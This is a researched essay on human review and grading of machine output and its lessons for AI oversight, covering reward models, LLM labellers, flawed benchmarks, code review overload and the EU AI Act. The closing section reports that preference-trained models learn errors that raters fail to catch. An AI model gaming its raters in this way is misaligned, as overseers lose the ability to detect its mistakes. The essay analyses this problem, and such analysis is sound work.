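Payment by the piece gives workers a reason to hurry. Suppose a requester pays 5 cents for a label that takes 40 seconds to do carefully. A careful worker earns $4.50 an hour, while a careless one who takes 20 seconds earns $9, or $8.10 if the requester rejects a tenth of her labels. The rejections hurt her more by lowering her approval rate to 90%, which shuts her out of any task that requires 95%. In Hara's records, about 38% of tasks had an approval requirement of some kind.

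Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found in 2009 that Mechanical Turk workers who were paid more did more work but were no more accurate. They asked the workers to put pictures from a traffic camera in the right order and paid them nothing extra, 1 cent, 5 cents or 10 cents for each set. Accuracy may not have improved because higher pay does not remove the reason to hurry, since someone who works twice as fast still earns twice as much. Higher pay also did not make workers feel generously treated. Those who got 1 cent thought about 5 cents would be fair, while those who got 10 cents thought 11 would be.

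This is a weak argument for low wages. The highest rate was only 10 cents, and the experiment was too short to show whether good workers would leave for better-paid tasks. Paying for accuracy can also have a different effect from paying more. In 2015 Chien-Ju Ho and colleagues found that bonuses for good work improved quality, but only when the bonuses were large enough and extra effort could improve the results. Extra effort helps in proofreading, because a second look finds more mistakes, but a bonus won't teach someone to tell two cat breeds apart.

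Better instructions and task design may improve work more than better pay does. In 2008 Aniket Kittur, Ed Chi and Bongwon Suh asked workers to rate the quality of Wikipedia articles, and nearly half of the written comments were useless. They then required workers to count an article's pictures and references and suggest keywords before rating it. Useless comments fell to about 3%, and the ratings came closer to those of experienced Wikipedia editors. The researchers could check the answers to the new questions, and inventing a response took almost as long as reading the article.

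Workers' beliefs about whether anybody will use their answers also seem to matter. Dana Chandler and Adam Kapelner hired about 2,500 people to mark cells in medical pictures. Workers who knew they were helping cancer researchers marked more pictures than those given no explanation, with about the same accuracy. Workers who were told nobody would keep their results marked as many pictures as those given no explanation but made more mistakes. One of GlobalLogic's raters told the Guardian that she and her colleagues did not know where their ratings went or how anybody used them.

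Tight deadlines do less harm when a task is simple. In 2016 Ranjay Krishna and colleagues had workers watch a rapid stream of pictures and press a key when they saw, say, a dog. The workers made many mistakes and often reacted late, but the researchers combined several workers' responses and corrected for the delay. This produced good labels up to ten times faster than usual. The method would not work for a rater who has to check facts. One rater at GlobalLogic had 30 minutes to read, check and rate an answer of about 500 words, and later 15, which made her doubt her ratings. In December 2024 Google told its contractors that raters could no longer skip subjects they did not understand, and should rate what they could and add a note. Google said the ratings were one of many measurements and did not directly change its models. Neither company published the ratings' accuracy before and after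 these changes, so the raters' doubts are plausible but have not been tested.

Evidence on turnover is even thinner. The Penn Treebank's correctors needed about a month to become proficient with part-of-speech tags, so a project that replaced its staff every few months would have to repeat that month of learning each time. To protect moderators from distress, Anubrata Das, Brandon Dang and Matthew Lease tested a tool in 2020 that blurred disturbing pictures until the moderator chose to reveal part of them. It reduced the emotional strain without making people slower or less accurate.

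Working conditions can also make poor work harder to detect. GlobalLogic gave the same answer to more than one rater, and raters who disagreed had to meet and settle on a rating. According to one rater, the more domineering person usually got the other to change her rating. Google's hidden tests may have had a similar effect, because a rater who expected to lose hours for an unusual answer had good reason to guess what Google wanted. In both cases, the ratings would agree more closely without being more accurate.

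## What does this history imply for people who oversee AI?

A rater who guesses what Google wants spoils a measurement. When developers train a chat model on such ratings, her guess also affects the answers other people get. Grading, labelling and reviewing have continued into the chatbot period, along with many of their problems. The biggest changes are the volume of output and the amount of checking that AI systems now do.

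| Before 2022 | Now |
|---|---|
| Google's raters compare two pages of search results | Raters compare two chatbot answers, and their choice helps to train the model |
| Several crowd workers vote on a picture | Several models label a text, and people settle the cases on which the models differ |
| A reviewer decides on posts that software has flagged | An engineer approves code that an AI tool has written |
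| Blanch's staff test a table by differences | A computer tests each step of a mathematical proof |

### From grading answers to training on them

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her insurer must pay for a flooded kitchen, and the chatbot drafts two answers. A rater picks the better one, which is easier than writing a good answer and avoids the problem of raters using a nine-point scale differently.

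OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Long Ouyang and colleagues described in early 2022, learned from such choices. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same request. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. The researchers used the pairs to train a second program, a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score r such that

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

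If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. The chat model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

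Rating chatbot answers combines two jobs that used to be separate, evaluating output and producing training data. Carroll's students graded translations without affecting the translation programs, but a rater's choice between two chatbot answers is also a training label. A reward model trained on these labels then scores far more answers than the rater ever read. The contractors in Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT study agreed with one another on about 73% of choices, a kappa of roughly 0.45 if they would agree half the time by chance. Högberg and colleagues point out that the InstructGPT researchers themselves called the 40 contractors "clearly not representative" of the people who would use the models.

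### Can a model replace the rater?

A reward model is already a machine grader, although it learns from people's choices. In December 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic described having a language model, instead of people, choose the less harmful of two answers by following principles that people had written.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) tests whether language models label text as reliably as people. It uses 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. Each study had a yes-or-no question, such as whether a statement was negative campaigning. The three researchers, all doctoral students, and 13 language models labelled the texts separately, following identical instructions. The first two rows of the table use Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, adjusts for chance agreement.

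| | Seven studies where the students agreed more | Seven studies where they agreed less |
|---|---|---|
| Students with one another | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Twelve of the models with the students | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Models' agreement with one student when the other two agreed | 89% | 81% |
| The same when the other two disagreed | 66% | 65% |

All but the oldest model agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with one another. The models seem to have done slightly better in the harder studies, but part of this comes from how the studies were sorted. A study went into the right-hand column because its three students had disagreed, so any chance errors in their answers lower the first row more than the second.

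The models had trouble with the same texts as the students, which suggests that the texts or the instructions were unclear. When the researchers rewrote the instructions for one study, agreement among the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64. This fits Manning's finding that many of the Treebank's inconsistencies came from gaps in its manual. The 165 crowd workers who labelled some of the texts agreed with the students less than the newer models did.

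Agreement does not show that the labels are right, since the students' answers were not a gold standard. The students had no training and did not discuss difficult cases, so a practised team would probably have agreed more. GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models, had helped to write the instructions, so the instructions may have suited the models, but the main results also held for three studies with their original, more detailed instructions.

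Nakamura and colleagues suggest having several models label every text and sending people the ones the models label differently. If some texts remain ambiguous, researchers should report a range. For example, if 300 of 1,000 speeches are clearly about taxes and another 100 could go either way, the share is between 30% and 40%. The method saves a lot of reading, but it has the same weakness as typing every card twice. Models that learned from similar text may all mislabel a speech in the same way, and nobody will look at it. People also need to check some texts at random, which the proposal includes.

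### Answer keys that experts had checked

Anyone who uses a test to compare AI systems also depends on its answers, and in 2026 the answers to several prominent tests turned out to contain many errors. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and automatic tests check whether the fix works. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers screen 1,699 candidate problems, with three engineers for each, to remove unfair ones.

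OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Most often, the tests required details that the problem description had left out. One test required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct repair failed if it used any other name.

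Those 82 problems are 16% of the test. If nobody could solve them from the description alone, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best model had already reached 81%. But some models' training data included the official solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, so a higher score could mean that a model had memorized more solutions.

The engineers who did the original screening may have missed these flaws because a required name looks obvious to someone who has seen the official repair. The later audit, like Manning's study of the Treebank, examined only cases where a program had failed, so it would mostly have missed tests that accepted wrong repairs.

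OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, after a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A program flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, classed 200 of these as broken. Engineers, who formed their own judgement before they saw the machine's analysis, classed 249 as broken. The engineers were more than twice as likely as the agents and researcher to say that a task's main problem was a test that let incomplete work pass. Neither group examined the other 445 tasks, so the audit could not show how many of those were also broken.

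FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, had a similar failure. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted the problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, and that people would check the flags. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the June result, in which Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

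Such problems are hard to vet because a typical one takes a specialist several hours to solve. A second mathematician who reads the official solution may repeat its mistakes. A model can solve the problem from scratch and provide a separate calculation for comparison, as Thompson's logarithms did for the Mathematical Tables Project, but somebody still has to decide which answer is right if the two differ.

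### More code than people could review

Code review shows what can happen when a machine produces drafts faster than people can check them. A programmer usually submits each change as a *pull request*, which a colleague reviews before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines an unnamed software company. In June 2025, its technology chief set a target for engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year.

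The researchers had records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers started using AI tools in different months, and the researchers compared each developer's output before and after the month that developer started. To account for company-wide trends, they also made comparisons with colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. How much of the increase AI caused is less clear, because developers chose when to start using it. The main estimate is 46% at the level of use in April 2026. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adopting AI at 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the usual level.

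Reviewers had to handle the extra work whatever its cause. The company's total volume rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The table converts the study's percentages into approximate counts per 100 pull requests the company had at the start.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
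| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| An AI program reviewed it | 19 | 260 |

People reviewed more code than before, but the number of pull requests that nobody reviewed increased ninefold. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comments. A reviewer who approves without commenting may have read the change carefully or just clicked a button, and the records don't show which.

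The company's revert rate, the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. It is reasonable to take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, as He and colleagues do.

But slower damage could increase even while the revert rate stays flat. Engineers undo a change only after somebody notices a problem, and they may notice fewer problems when fewer people read the code. A security flaw can stay hidden for years, and hard-to-maintain code may never fail in a way that makes anyone undo it. Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but the researchers could not tell whether the bugs were old or new.

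This was one company with generous AI budgets, but other studies also find gaps in review. In open-source AI projects, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no signs of AI use, a rate that changed little between 2024 and 2026. For the most automated contributors, which it calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% to below 30%. AI review may not solve the problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found no evidence that AI review eased their difficulties with volume, although overloaded teams may be the most likely to adopt it.

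### When a computer checks the proof

Mathematicians faced a similar flood on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts covered 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems. A referee may need months to check one difficult paper, so OpenAI also published many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

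About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's AI math papers had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one had a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript. It also revised 14 others. Infobae says that experts found the error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it.

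The three manuscripts shared one mistake, like the logarithm tables copied from one another. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and thought only seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports.

Like Blanch's test by differences, Lean can detect an error that a checker might miss by reading. But Lean checks a proof only against the statement somebody has written in its language. Suppose a paper claims that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and the Lean version covers only even numbers up to 100. Lean will accept a correct proof of this weaker statement, so a person has to notice the difference.

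A mismatch has already occurred with OpenAI's best-known proof, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then found that the Lean code does not match the written proof. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. Even if the computer's check is sound, then, a mathematician who reads the paper may be studying an argument that nobody has checked.

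Formal proof also allows answers to be checked without an answer key. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 unsolved problems and count one as solved only when a system proves or disproves it in Lean. People still have to state each problem correctly. Few other kinds of work have such a test; no program can prove, for example, that a translation reads well or that a benefit claim deserves sympathy.

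### What Article 14 requires

European law relies on people where no such proof is available. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for "high-risk" systems, including some that screen job applicants or help decide who gets public benefits. Article 14 requires the companies that supply these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use.

The oversight required depends on the risk and the setting. Where appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, spot malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and to stop the system. The article names automation bias and requires a design that enables overseers to remain aware of it. Article 26 also requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and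 support.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest remedy, since explaining it to Skitka's students prevented only some of their errors. The Act also does not limit how many cases a person may have to review in an hour.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

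The rule would catch many careless matches, but it might not have protected Brandon Mayfield, because four experts agreed on his fingerprint. The word "separately" does not clearly bar the second person from knowing the first one's conclusion.

These duties were due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and biometric identification. It postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

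### Is human review a necessary safeguard?

The best reason to require human review is that a program works only from its inputs. If something outside them, such as a broken leg, makes a case unusual, the program may treat it as an ordinary one. A person may know about the broken leg, and can also hear an appeal, explain a decision and be held responsible for it.

YouTube's mistaken removals in 2020 give this position some support, although a stricter policy may explain some of them. The San Francisco forecasters also give it some support, since they had satellite pictures that the computer's guidance did not use.

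But Leli and Filskov's clinicians had no extra information, and they made the formula's answers worse. The evidence better supports using a person who has extra information or hears appeals than one who checks every answer. An appeal brings new information from someone with a reason to find the mistake. People can't appeal decisions they never learn about, so some unprompted checking is still necessary.

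### Does review legitimise systems it cannot check?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, and that the policies let governments defend faulty algorithms by pointing to the official who has the last word. He would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could review the agency's case before it went ahead.

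The early mammogram software illustrates his concern. Radiologists made every decision, and Medicare paid extra for the software for years before large studies found no benefit. At He's company, most approvals came without a comment, so a record that a person approved a change may be less reassuring than it sounds.

The Swedish mammogram trial and the weather forecasters' record suggest that Green is too pessimistic about people. In both cases somebody measured the results, which is what Green wants agencies to do. In practice, though, such evidence soon goes out of date. The Swedish researchers finished enrolling women in 2022 and published the full results in 2026, and an agency that replaces its model every few months can't wait that long each time. It could still test its reviewers regularly with cases whose answers it knows.

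### Who takes the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the person closest to an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and its makers. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent a valve the signal to close, so the operators thought the valve had closed. It was still open, yet public accounts focused on the operators' mistakes.

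The workers in this history often suffered the consequences of decisions they did not control. Google's raters could lose work hours for disagreeing with a hidden answer, even if that answer was wrong. Similarly, an engineer with twice as many pull requests to review could get the blame for a fault she had no time to find.

Blame can also make a reviewer less useful. If she faces the lopsided incentives that Snellman described among forecasters, she has good reason to approve whatever the machine recommends.

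Some operators who get the blame are at fault. The FBI's examiners explained away a difference they could see in the Madrid print. But the Inspector General also criticised the laboratory's procedures, which is fairer than blaming only the examiners or only the system. Whether a reviewer deserves blame depends largely on whether she had the time, information and authority to act differently.

### Could people audit samples instead?

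Another position is that people should set the standards and check samples, while machines check the rest. The best argument for it is that no other arrangement can keep up with the volume. Machines also find errors that people have missed, as they did in the FrontierMath review. Google's raters and TREC's assessors already worked much this way.

If auditors check a random sample of n outputs and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. With 300 outputs, this limit is about 1%. If the auditors miss 30% of errors, as Wolfe's volunteers did with rare targets, the limit rises to about 1.4%.

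By the same formula, auditors would have to check 30,000 outputs without finding a disaster to be equally confident that disasters happen less than once in 10,000. Rare and serious errors therefore need targeted checks, or a person who decides before the system acts. Samples are better suited to large numbers of small, reversible decisions, such as image labels or ordinary moderation.

A machine that checks another machine also needs to be independent of it. A reviewer program that learned from the same code as the writer program may accept the same bad coding practices, just as both card operators accepted the badly written 1. A company can reassure the public by pointing to its audits as easily as by pointing to a reviewer. TikTok, for example, published a high accuracy figure for its automated removals although it reversed millions of decisions after complaints.

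### Where the comparison fails

Most people in this history could recognise a correct result. Anybody can tell that a picture shows a cat, and even the MYCIN experts, who often disagreed, gave a medical student lower marks than a specialist. Some AI output is too difficult for its reviewers to judge. In October 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved part of another famous problem, on Yang–Mills theory in physics. The Hindustan Times reports that the proof is 1,147 pages long and that five physicists are deciding what to do with it before anybody else can read it. A Lean proof could eventually settle whether the argument is valid. No such test exists for a plan to reorganise a hospital, and the plan's results may take years to appear.

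Older systems also usually waited for people. An unreadable envelope stayed at the plant until a keyer answered, and a translation stayed on the corrector's desk. AI agents, which carry out tasks such as sending messages or changing files, may finish before anybody looks. Moderation software already acted before people reviewed its decisions, but a platform could restore a wrongly removed post more easily than anyone can take back a payment to a stranger.

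The platforms' thresholds depended mainly on how confident the software was. For agents, companies also have to consider whether an action can be undone. They can require approval before irreversible steps, but if they require it for every step, reviewers will face a long run of harmless requests and tend to miss the rare dangerous one.

The largest difference from earlier systems is that developers train chat models on what raters like. A postal address reader's mistakes had nothing to do with what keyers found convincing. Suppose a chat model gives 100 wrong answers, a rater notices 70 of them, and training on her ratings removes 90% of the mistakes she notices and none of the others. That leaves 37 wrong answers, and she notices seven of them. The model has improved, but she now catches 19% of its errors instead of 70%. Judging by her ratings, errors have fallen by 90%, but the actual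 drop is 63%.

In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on human preferences and gave people a few minutes to judge the answers. The training made the models more convincing without making them more accurate. People accepted wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often on questions about a long text, and about 18 points more often on programming problems.

Chat models can learn to make errors that raters like, much as spammers have long adapted their posts to what moderators let through. But a platform's reviewers could treat spammers as opponents, whereas a chat model's raters help to train the system whose mistakes they are supposed to find. More raters with the same blind spots would not help. To find these errors, developers need evidence that did not come from the ratings, such as how a program behaves when it runs, a formal proof, or an answer that an expert had time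 to work out first.
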